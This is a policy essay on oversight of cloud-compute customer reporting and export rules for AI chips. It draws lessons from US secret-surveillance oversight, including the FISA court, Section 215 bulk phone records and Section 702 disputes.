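# Oversight of cloud-compute customer reporting: lessons from secret surveillance oversight in the United States

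## What compute reporting and secret surveillance oversight are

Compute reporting is a legal requirement that companies renting out computing power identify their customers and tell the government about some of them. "Compute" is the industry's word for processing power and the chips that supply it. Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of compute, which developers commonly rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on the machines in its data centers.

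Secret surveillance oversight is the system through which judges, legislators and a small board in the United States check intelligence programs that the public cannot see. It developed in stages from the 1970s. Outsiders learned much of what they know about how it worked in practice after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. In both compute reporting and secret surveillance, a private company gives the government information about its customers, and the government has reasons to keep the details secret.

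### Renting compute and knowing the customer

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and few companies have the money and engineers to run clusters of that size. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) described how many leading AI developers therefore train and host their models on the machines of the big cloud companies, sometimes paying with credits that those companies give them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud then held about two-thirds of a world market of roughly $180 billion. This concentration helps a government that wants to know who is building powerful AI, because a handful of firms hold the billing records for much of the field. A cloud provider can also cut off a customer in the middle of a job, whereas a chip maker loses control of a chip once it is delivered.

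Renting also left a gap in export controls. From October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but its rules did not clearly forbid those companies from renting the same chips in a third country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of such chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.) Data centers were built there to supply computing power to customers in China.

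The remedy officials chose comes from banking. Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, so that money launderers and terrorists find it harder to use the financial system. American banks may not tell a customer that they have filed such a report.

The Commerce Department proposed a version of compute reporting for cloud providers in January 2024. A provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and find out who really owned the account. If a foreign customer set out to train a large AI model, the provider would report the training, the computing power the customer expected to use, the start and end dates, and some facts about the model and the customer's cybersecurity. The same duties would apply to resellers, who buy cloud capacity in bulk and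 sell it on. Where the department saw a threat, it could make the provider close the account. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a later BIS rule, in force since November 19, 2026, expects exporters of advanced chips to keep records of the checks that foreign data centers make on who owns their customers. Some researchers want a reporting threshold that moves as the largest models grow.

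The analogy with banking is limited, despite the shared name. A bank can see its customers' transactions directly. A cloud provider can see how much capacity a customer uses and who pays for it, but Allison and Triolo point out that it would probably have to ask the customer how the model was trained, how the customer tested it for safety and whether intruders had ever broken in. Part of a compute report would then rest on customer statements that the provider couldn't easily check, so the government's file on a customer could be wrong even if no official had misused it.

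### The court, the committees and the board

Until the mid-1970s, subcommittees of the two Armed Services committees were formally responsible for overseeing the intelligence agencies, but nobody outside the executive branch watched them closely. Then the press reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and in 1975 each chamber of Congress set up an investigation, the Senate's led by Frank Church and the House's by Otis Pike. According to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, they found illegal wiretapping and cover-ups as well as the spying. Within three years, Congress set up a permanent committee in each chamber and a special court. The board was created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

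Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, in 1978 through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*, Congress was responding to the Church investigation and to a 1972 Supreme Court decision suggesting that national security wiretaps might need a warrant. The court has eleven federal district judges, up from seven before 2001, who serve part-time for at most seven years. The chief justice alone chooses them, and the Senate, which has already confirmed them as district judges, does not vote again. They review the government's secret applications, and can demand more facts or call in the lawyer and a witness from the agency. They can refuse a request, narrow it or attach conditions, and their orders bind telephone and internet companies as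 well as the agencies. According to the court, only the government appears when it applies for surveillance, though the judges may appoint an amicus, an outside lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance, to give an independent view. The government's reason, given in its online guide *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, is that warning a target would generally defeat the purpose of the surveillance. Judges hear ordinary criminal wiretap requests in the same one-sided way.

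The Senate and House intelligence committees are made up of serving legislators. The resolution governing the Senate committee reserves eight seats for members of four other committees, split evenly between the parties, and gives the majority a one-vote edge among the rest. Party leaders in effect choose the members. In the House, the Speaker appoints them. A 1980 law requires the agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" and to report illegal activity and serious failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). The Senate committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence* let every member read all the papers the committee receives and let the committee subpoena witnesses and documents, but five senators must request an inquiry before one can begin. The House committee's *Rules of the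 Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* for 2025–26 leave that decision to the chair, who must consult the senior member of the minority party and may also end an inquiry. Neither committee can order an agency to stop a program. They can influence agencies through legislation, including the annual bill that authorizes intelligence spending, but other committees decide how much money the agencies actually get. Members may not reveal secrets on their own. The Senate committee can vote to publish something and, if the president objects in writing, can take the matter to the full Senate.

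The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the smallest of the three overseers. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. It reviews counterterrorism programs, and its members and staff can read secret agency records and interview officials. It can advise and publish reports, but it cannot order an agency to do anything, and it has to ask the attorney general to subpoena documents from a private company. The board has also been fragile. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, it got its first full-time chairman only in May 2013, and President Trump removed three members in January 2025.

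### What the law permitted and what Snowden revealed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI ask the FISA court to order a company to hand over business records relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. In May 2006 the court accepted a much wider use of the law than requests for a particular suspect's car rental or bank records, which is what a reader of the statute would probably have expected. The government argued that all call records were relevant, because analysts could find the few suspicious connections only by searching the whole set. Phone companies then gave the NSA the records of most Americans' calls in bulk, every day. The records included the two numbers, the time and the length of each call, but not what the callers said.

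Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, instead let the government collect the content of messages by targeting foreigners outside the United States. American communications companies had to help, and the government needed no individual warrant. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted a certification for the whole program, together with rules on whom the agencies could target and how they could search and keep what they collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed those documents against the statute and the Constitution, but it did not "rule on each proposed target." Messages from an American to a foreign target could still end up in the database, where an analyst might later find them with a query, such as a search for that American's name or email address. In June 2026 the provision was within hours of expiring and Congress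 had not renewed it, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026).

Most Americans did not know about the phone program until June 5, 2013, when the Guardian published one of the FISA court's orders. It required a division of Verizon, the telephone company, to give the NSA all its call records daily for about three months, and it forbade the company to reveal that the order existed. The next day, the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, the NSA's name for its collection from large internet companies under Section 702. Snowden came forward as the source within the week. Congress ended the bulk collection of call records with the USA Freedom Act of 2015.

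### Secrecy and deference

By the time the Guardian published the Verizon order, FISA court judges had been renewing orders like it for seven years. The intelligence committees had been briefed on the program, but the board, whose chairman was only weeks into the job, had hardly had time to examine it. Although two of the three overseers knew about the program, the public could not debate whether the government should hold most Americans' call records until a contractor leaked the order. How did that happen, and what would prevent it from happening with reports on cloud customers?

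The word "secret" is used for two different faults, secrecy and deference. Secrecy means that outsiders cannot see what the agency does or what the overseer decides. Deference means that the overseer accepts the agency's account of the facts or the law without testing it. Oversight before 1975 had a great deal of both. Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some described the attitude of the responsible committees as "benign neglect". The two faults also reinforce each other. A judge who hears only one side in a closed room gets no competing account, and nobody outside can notice that a doubtful claim went unquestioned.

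A court can test the government's claims even when the proceedings are secret. In 2022 a private party that had received a Section 702 directive, a demand to help with collection, asked the FISA court to change it or set it aside. The court took written arguments from both sides, held a hearing and changed the directive, and the higher court that reviews its decisions upheld the ruling in 2023. Outsiders could see almost nothing of the dispute while it went on, and the government has not released the name of the party that won. The court can also side with the government after hearing both sides, as it did in 2008 when it ordered Yahoo to comply. Both disputes reached the judges because a private party objected, so they are poor evidence of how hard the court presses the government when nobody is there to oppose it.

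The opposite case, deference without secrecy, is easier to find outside intelligence. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen who had stayed in his part of California after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. His lawyers argued in open court, and the justices published their opinions, including three dissents. The majority accepted the army's judgment that the exclusion was a military necessity. Justice Robert Jackson objected that no court had taken any evidence on whether it was.

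Secrecy did play some part here. Government lawyers had held back intelligence reports that contradicted the army, and a federal judge threw out the conviction in 1983 after researchers found them. But Jackson could see without those reports that nobody had proved the claim. In a milder example, the statute, the arguments and the ruling were all public. For forty years, until the Supreme Court changed course in 2024, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently.

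Secrecy and deference need different remedies. Publishing more helps against secrecy, but an overseer who defers needs a second source of facts or arguments, such as a lawyer for the other side or an auditor who can open the files. The Commerce Department could publish exact yearly totals of the reports it receives from cloud providers while its overseer took its word that each one was handled properly. It could also keep every customer's name confidential and still let a cleared auditor read any files the auditor chose.

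Defenders and critics of the phone-records program disagree partly along this line. Defenders say that judges and legislators knew about the program and approved it, and that only the public was unaware, as it has to be with most intelligence work. Critics answer that the approvals relied on the government's own description of the program and its own reading of the statute. The number of approvals cannot settle this, because a judge could have approved the program after careful review or simply on trust. The questions the overseers asked, and what they did when an answer turned out to be wrong, are better evidence.

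## Establish what is reported, to whom, and what stays secret

An overseer can ask good questions only about records it knows exist. Section 215 was public before 2013, but readers could not tell from its text that the government was collecting phone records in bulk. Compute reporting starts from a better position because the government has published the main rule. But a reader still has to piece together several documents to learn which facts about a cloud customer reach the government, which stay in a company's files, and who may look at them.

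### From a research proposal to a proposed rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out the idea in its present form in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They asked the US government to make compute providers identify the customers who rent enough capacity to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Officials would then hear about an unusually large training run while it was under way, and a foreign company that could not buy chips could no longer rent them unnoticed. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to spare most customers, which officials would revise with industry's help as models grew. They also thought the government would need to build up its own capacity to run the scheme.

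In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and six colleagues found more useful information in the data providers already hold than Allison and Triolo did. Allison and Triolo expected a provider to have to ask its customers for much of it. From the number of chips, the hours of use and similar technical records, a provider can estimate how much compute a job used and whether the customer was training a model or running one, without reading the customer's code or data. Those records don't show what the customer wants the model for. An auditor could therefore check the size of a training run against the provider's logs, but would have to rely on the customer's own account of its purpose.

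The government had begun on the identity half of such a scheme before either paper appeared. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order was aimed at foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers under false names and abandoning them before investigators could catch up. President Biden's executive order on AI, of October 30, 2023, added the training reports, under which a cloud provider would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own test, the order counted a model as large if training it took more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. Researchers estimated that no model then on the market had taken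 that many operations to train.

Commerce combined the two orders in its January 2024 proposal. The provider would have kept an identity file on each foreign customer and sent Commerce a yearly certification describing its checks. It would have sent the training report to Commerce within 15 days of learning about the run. Foreign resellers would have reported to the American provider, which would have passed the reports on. The government would therefore have held records on a few very large customers, while the companies kept a much larger set of records on everyone else.

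Commerce took comments on the proposal until the end of April 2024 but did not finalize it while Biden was in office. Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, which removed the legal basis for the training reports. The identity checks still had a legal basis because his own 2021 order remained in effect.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) attached conditions to the chips that foreign data centers buy, instead of asking American cloud companies about their customers. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it binds companies at once and the agency considers comments afterwards. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced American chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will give a company from certain countries access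 to a large amount of compute. The countries are Macau and those in Country Group D:5, the list of places under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the D:5 group at 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A customer falls under the rule if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, so the rule covers a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

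Readers who search for the rule under "artificial intelligence" may miss it, because American documents of late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used AI. A footnote in the rule traces the change to Executive Order 14434. The chips and models are the same kind as before. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A watchdog with authority over Commerce alone could therefore inspect the agency that holds the files, but not the offices that decided what to put in them.

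The license requirement applies above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of a chip's power, and the aggregate figure adds up all the chips the customer can access. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings on one network. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests that each customer's chips count separately. If so, a data center could rent several hundred chips to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a license. A single customer could also stay under the threshold at each of several unlinked providers, although it would struggle to train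 one large model across them.

The requirement also applies to chips that a data center already owns. An operator that starts giving a restricted customer more than the threshold needs its own license, even if the original sale was lawful, and a supplier that ships without a license must warn the buyer of this. The requirement still applies when access goes through an intermediary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and operators that they may need to know about their customers' customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the example of a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company. Before this, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final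 Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A supplier's obligations depend on what it knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company avoids finding out. The November rule gives suppliers a strong reason to find out. Katten tells clients that if a data center withholds information about its customers, the supplier is "presumed to know" of a forbidden use. National Law Review describes the same refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. A supplier could resolve a red flag with information from another source, whereas a presumption would make it prove that nothing was wrong. Under either reading, a data center that refuses to answer will probably not get its chips.

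The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried a milder form of this in January. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against licenses for certain chips going to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The Federal Register text required, among other conditions, that the company receiving the chips use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized users from reaching them remotely. That condition applied to buyers seeking a license, whereas the November rule requires suppliers to look into customers to learn whether they need a license at all.

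The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat. The exception is sensible policy, but applying it requires knowing how a customer uses its chips. Ownership papers can show that the customer's parent is in Beijing, but not whether the chips are ranking videos or training a language model. The technical records that Heim and his colleagues describe would help, though a recommender is also a model that has to be trained and run. A supplier three steps removed from the work would depend on the data center for this information, and the data center would often depend on the customer.

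Data centers that were already serving restricted customers above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026, or by February 17, 2027. A pending application is not enough. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of past deployments contestable. Companies can raise these points in comments until January 19, 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime.

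A second license requirement covers advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. These chips now generally need a license even if the data center serves nobody from the restricted countries, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Chips for companies with U.S. headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if someone reports on them monthly.

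It is unclear who has to report. Katten assigns the duty to the American company that receives the chips, while Morrison Foerster assigns it to the firm that exports or transfers them. An auditor would need to settle this to know which company's records to examine. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the reporting instructions outside the rule, on a page headed *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, which warns that they "may change". If those instructions determine which facts a company must report, BIS could require more facts without amending the regulation.

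### Which facts reach the government

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) sorts the new duties into licenses, reports and due diligence. The government receives information through licenses and reports, while information from due diligence mostly goes to suppliers.

Suppose a data center in Japan wants to buy servers from an American manufacturer and expects to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a company whose parent is in Shenzhen. The data center checks who owns the customer, and the manufacturer asks for the records of that check and keeps them. If the manufacturer wants to go ahead, it applies to BIS for a license and reports the customer's identity and the intended use in the application. If the manufacturer drops the sale, it files no application and the records stay in its files, so BIS may never hear of the customer.

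Suppose the same customer wants only 500 chips. The sale needs no license, but the data center and the manufacturer still have to make their checks to confirm that it is lawful. The government gets no routine report on this customer, while a private company in another country holds proof of who owns it. The same would be true of a Japanese university or a French bank renting space in the building if the data center had to show that neither had a Chinese parent. The November rule therefore creates many private records about customers who are doing nothing it restricts.

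BIS can still get those records. Export regulations require companies to keep certain records, generally for five years, and to produce them when BIS asks. Congress chose a similar arrangement for phone records in 2015, when it left them with the phone companies, but the NSA then needed a FISA court order tied to a specific search term to get them. BIS can ask an exporter for its records without going to a judge. The usual justification is that the government has long regulated exporting closely, but the customer in the file may have exported nothing.

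Information also moves from the government to companies. BIS can notify an individual supplier that a particular shipment needs a license because of the risk that the chips will end up in the restricted use. The notice binds the supplier, and BIS need not publish it. When the government used such notices in August 2022 to restrict sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China, the public found out because Nvidia told its shareholders. The published rules did not include the most important restriction then in force on those chips.

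Other governments are collecting information too. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A customer of a Malaysian data center could therefore appear in the files of the operator, an American supplier, BIS and, at least indirectly, the Malaysian government. Different confidentiality laws would cover each file.

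The export rule appears not to cover a Chinese-owned company that rents machines in Virginia. Export law applies to goods that leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries, and BIS describes the rule's purpose as controlling computing power in foreign data centers. The 2024 proposal would have covered that company because it sought information from American cloud providers about their foreign customers. Identifying who is training large models, wherever they are, would require both approaches.

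### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia rates the main server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The Vanguard USA repeats TechCrunch's estimate of 750 chips. Nvidia's later B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold.

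If 760 H100s ran at full speed for ninety days (about 7.8 million seconds), they would do about 5.8×10^24 operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed because chips wait for data and for one another. If the customer gets 35 percent of the maximum, the total is about 2×10^24.

That is one-fiftieth of the 10^26 operations in Biden's 2023 order. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than twelve years to reach the old threshold, or about 38,000 H100s to reach it in 90 days. For reporting to apply, the order also required a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, and 760 H100s have less than 1 percent of that speed.

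The new threshold also catches substantial work. OpenAI used about 3×10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and the 760 chips could match that in two weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the final training of DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading American models at the end of 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours. It used H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections between chips. A customer at the new threshold would use that many chip-hours in about five months, although the figure excludes earlier experiments.

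The thresholds also measure different things. The 2023 order's threshold was based on the number of operations in a training run, which nobody knows for certain until the run ends. TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at one time, which is usually in the contract before the customer starts computing, and an auditor can check it by counting chips. A TPP threshold also applies to customers who only run finished models, a use the 2023 order did not cover. But a customer who stays just under 12,000,000 TPP can compute for years without crossing the threshold, so someone who wanted early warning of very powerful models would want a count of operations too.

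### Who may see the reports and who may review them

The November rule operates under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and two sections of that law determine much of what outsiders can learn and challenge. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), requires officials to withhold from the public any information they obtain through license applications, reporting and record-keeping requirements, or enforcement, even in response to freedom-of-information requests. The Secretary of Commerce may release the information after determining that doing so is in the national interest, and congressional committees with jurisdiction may request it.

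Exporters have good reasons to want this protection. A license application can disclose a company's customers, prices and plans, which competitors could use. Companies would probably tell the government less if they expected publication. A public list of customers just under the threshold would also show evaders how others had avoided reporting. These are good reasons to keep names and contracts secret, but weaker reasons to withhold totals, such as how many reports BIS received in a year, which would identify nobody if the numbers were large enough.

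Section 4820(h) is narrower than the secrecy around the phone program because it restrains only the government. Verizon had to keep its order secret, and banks must keep quiet about their reports, but section 4820(h) does not by itself stop a supplier or data center from telling a customer what it has passed to BIS. A company that thinks a demand is wrong can therefore complain in public.

The section also does not protect records that never reach BIS. Protection for the ownership records a chip supplier holds depends on contracts and on any privacy law that applies where the supplier keeps them. Some chip suppliers also rent out computing power, as Nvidia does through DGX Cloud, so a data center may have to show its customer list to a competitor.

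The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts most actions under the export law from the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that act, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect, and a company harmed by an agency's decision can ask a court whether the agency had evidence and gave sensible reasons. Because of the exemption, the November rule could take effect on the day it was published, with comments to follow.

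The courts have enforced the exemption. In 2020 Commerce added Changji Esquel Textile, a cotton-spinning company in Xinjiang, to its list of restricted foreign companies over alleged forced labor. The company sued, arguing that the export law did not allow a listing on human-rights grounds. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The judges held that ordinary review was unavailable, so the company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its legal powers, which they thought it was unlikely to do. A data center that said BIS had confused its customer with a similarly named Chinese company would face the same difficulty, because an agency that makes a factual mistake has rarely plainly exceeded its powers.

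Defenders of the exemption argue that BIS needs to act quickly. If it had to propose a restriction and take comments for months, the companies it was worried about could buy or rent as much as possible before the restriction took effect. They add that export licensing depends on intelligence and diplomacy, which judges are badly placed to weigh, and that a company still gets a hearing before the government can fine it. The argument for speed is strong when a rule is new, but it has less to do with whether a court may later examine how BIS handled a particular customer's file.

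Through the exemption, Congress wrote deference into the statute by telling judges in advance not to ask the usual questions about export controls. The judges who approved the phone program, by contrast, had the power to ask hard questions. The 2024 proposal would have been easier to challenge because Commerce based it on emergency economic powers, which carry no such exemption. A cloud provider or customer could have sued in the ordinary way. By moving customer checks from cloud regulation to export control, the government also removed them from the court review that most federal rules face.

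A refused applicant can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, but that appeal stays within the agency. The customer may not know that an application named it. If a supplier declines to sell, BIS has made no decision that anyone could appeal.

| Item reported | Recipient | Who may see it | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data center's checks on who owns its customers | The chip supplier, which keeps the records | The supplier, and BIS if it asks | BIS, when it inspects the supplier |
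| License application for chips that will serve a restricted customer | BIS | Other departments that help decide licenses; congressional committees on request; the public only if the Commerce Secretary finds release in the national interest | The Under Secretary, if the applicant appeals; courts, for constitutional claims or a plain excess of power |
| Monthly report on chips for US-headquartered companies in the five countries | BIS (Katten and Morrison Foerster differ on who files) | Commerce officials; congressional committees on request; the public on the same terms as above | BIS, and Commerce's inspector general if the office chooses to audit |
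| Notice that a particular shipment needs a license | The supplier, from BIS | BIS and the supplier, which may disclose it | Courts, on the same narrow grounds as for a license |
| Training report on a foreign customer (2024 proposal only) | The Commerce Department | Commerce officials | Courts, under the ordinary rules for federal agencies |

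## Publish what the reporting duty means in law

The November 2026 rule is public, but the officials who apply it decide what its words mean and do not always announce their decisions. A binding interpretation of a public law is called secret law when it is kept from the public. For seven years, the phone-records program relied on secret law about the meaning of the seemingly harmless word "relevant".

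### How "relevant" came to cover every call

Congress added the word "relevant" to Section 215 in March 2006, partly to tighten the section. From then on, the FBI had to give the FISA court facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records it wanted were relevant to an authorized investigation. The court could order only the kinds of records that a grand jury, the panel of citizens that investigates crimes, could demand by subpoena.

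About eleven weeks later, on May 24, 2006, a FISA court judge approved the bulk collection of phone records. The central claim in the government's supporting memorandum, quoted by the surveillance-law blog emptywheel, was that information is relevant if it "bears upon, or is pertinent to" an investigation. The judge signed the order without writing an opinion on whether that claim was right. The court had to renew its approval about every 90 days, and many different judges did so, dozens of times, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In December 2008 one of them explained why a separate statute protecting phone customers' records did not bar the collection, but he did not discuss what "relevant" meant.

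The government argued that it needed the whole set of records because the NSA does not know in advance which numbers terrorists use, and an analyst who starts from one suspicious number can discover the others only by following its calls. The government could add that the judges let analysts search only from a number that officials had reasonable grounds to associate with a listed terrorist group.

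Claire Eagan was the first judge to explain in writing why collecting phone records in bulk satisfied Section 215. She issued her opinion on August 22, 2013, eleven weeks after the Guardian published the Verizon order, and amended it a week later. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion*, she compared the section with the law on getting phone records in ordinary criminal cases, which requires the government to offer "specific and articulable facts" and show that the records are "material" as well as relevant. Congress had put neither requirement in Section 215, and Eagan inferred that it wanted a lower standard. Because analysts could find the terrorist calls only after gathering everything, she held that "the whole production is relevant to the ongoing investigation out of necessity". emptywheel (2013) attacked this step when the opinion came out. Eagan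 also relied on the fact that Congress had renewed the section after the administration offered members a classified account of the program. Courts often presume that legislators who re-enact a law accept the way judges have read it.

Eagan had heard only government lawyers and witnesses. In July they told her that they were still preparing an updated legal analysis of the seven-year-old program. The government published that analysis on August 9, and Eagan wrote that she had not reviewed it. On August 23 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court asked for a declassification review of her opinion, according to its *BR 13-109 Order* (2013), and it published a redacted version on September 17.

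The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, had meanwhile sued. It lost before a trial judge, but on May 7, 2015, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Judge Gerard Lynch (2015), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, accepted that "relevant" is a broad word but held that the records had to be relevant to a particular investigation. The government had in effect treated counterterrorism as a single investigation and any record that might someday prove useful as relevant to it, so the requirement excluded almost nothing. The same reasoning would let the government collect bank, medical and email records in bulk, since terrorists leave traces in those too.

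The comparison with grand juries also weakened the government's case. A grand jury can demand many records, but normally only those about particular people or companies over a particular period. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) account of the ruling, the phone orders covered every record, even "records that do not yet exist", and no grand jury subpoena had ever gone that far. The judges thought Congress would have said so plainly if it had wanted to create such a power.

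Lynch rejected the argument that Congress had approved the reading by renewing the section. He answered that legislators cannot ratify a program unknown to many of them and to everyone outside government (The Intercept, 2015). Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, the main author of the Patriot Act, had already said that neither he nor anyone else imagined using it for bulk domestic surveillance.

The government was right that analysts tracing contacts need records of people who turn out to be innocent. But its argument is too broad as a reading of the statute, because it would apply to any database in which a suspect might appear. Some judges continued to accept it. In June 2015 a FISA court judge declined to follow the Second Circuit and let the program run for its last months. By then Congress had kept the word "relevant" but also required a specific search term. The House committee wrote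 that it wanted to "restore meaningful limits" to relevance, as quoted by emptywheel. Judges and legislators could have debated the government's reading in 2006 if it had been published then.

### Two later disputes over a definition

The 2022 dispute in which a private party defeated the government was also about a definition. Section 702 lets the government direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help with collection. The definition covered phone companies, email services, firms that store data for the public, and "any other communication service provider" with access to communications. The FISA court decided that the company did not fit this definition. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA court, agreed in 2023 and noted that Congress could amend the definition if it saw a gap. The government released both opinions but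 blacked out what the company did. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that the company was a data center.

That month Congress widened the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or may do so. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. Critics, including Senator Ron Wyden, said the new wording could still cover a landlord or a repair company with access to an office's router. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition only to the type of provider in the court case. But the government had blacked out that type in the published opinions, so their readers could not check whether the department was keeping its promise.

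Supporters of the change reasonably argued that communications now sit in data centers and that naming the company would tell foreign targets which one to avoid. That is a good reason to hide the company's name, but a weaker reason to hide the words "data center", which describe thousands of buildings. The distinction matters for compute because a compute rule regulates data center companies, and their lawyers need to know which duties apply.

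The second dispute was over the word "query". Since April 2024 the law has required FBI agents to record why they are searching Section 702 data for an American's communications and to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), agents had avoided these steps with a filter tool, and after the Justice Department reported switching it off in early 2025, the FBI used another. A filter lets an analyst start with a broad search and narrow the results to messages involving one person, who may be an American. The government has not published its legal argument, but Congress defined a query as using search terms to "retrieve" communications, and an agency lawyer could argue that narrowing results already on the screen retrieves nothing new.

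The FISA court apparently disagreed on March 17, 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays press reports that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters, because narrowing the results to one American's messages amounted to searching for that person. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026) reported that the NSA and other agencies also used such tools and that the Justice Department was appealing. The court still approved Section 702 collection for another year. When Congress let the provision lapse on June 12, the government kept collecting under that ruling, which the public could not read.

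The disputed reading also affected the statistics, because agencies did not have to count a filtered search if it was not a query. The Brennan Center concludes that the published 2025 counts of searches for Americans are incomplete. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet reported 98.9 percent FBI compliance on such searches. WIRED found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's findings. Yearly totals of compute reports would have the same weakness if officials could privately decide what counted as a report.

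### The deadline for publishing the March ruling

Congress had tried to prevent this with the USA Freedom Act of 2015, which requires the director of national intelligence to review every FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and to publish as much of it as practicable, with redactions if necessary. The director may withhold an opinion on national security grounds, but must then release an unclassified summary of the interpretation. In 2024 Congress set a 180-day limit on the review.

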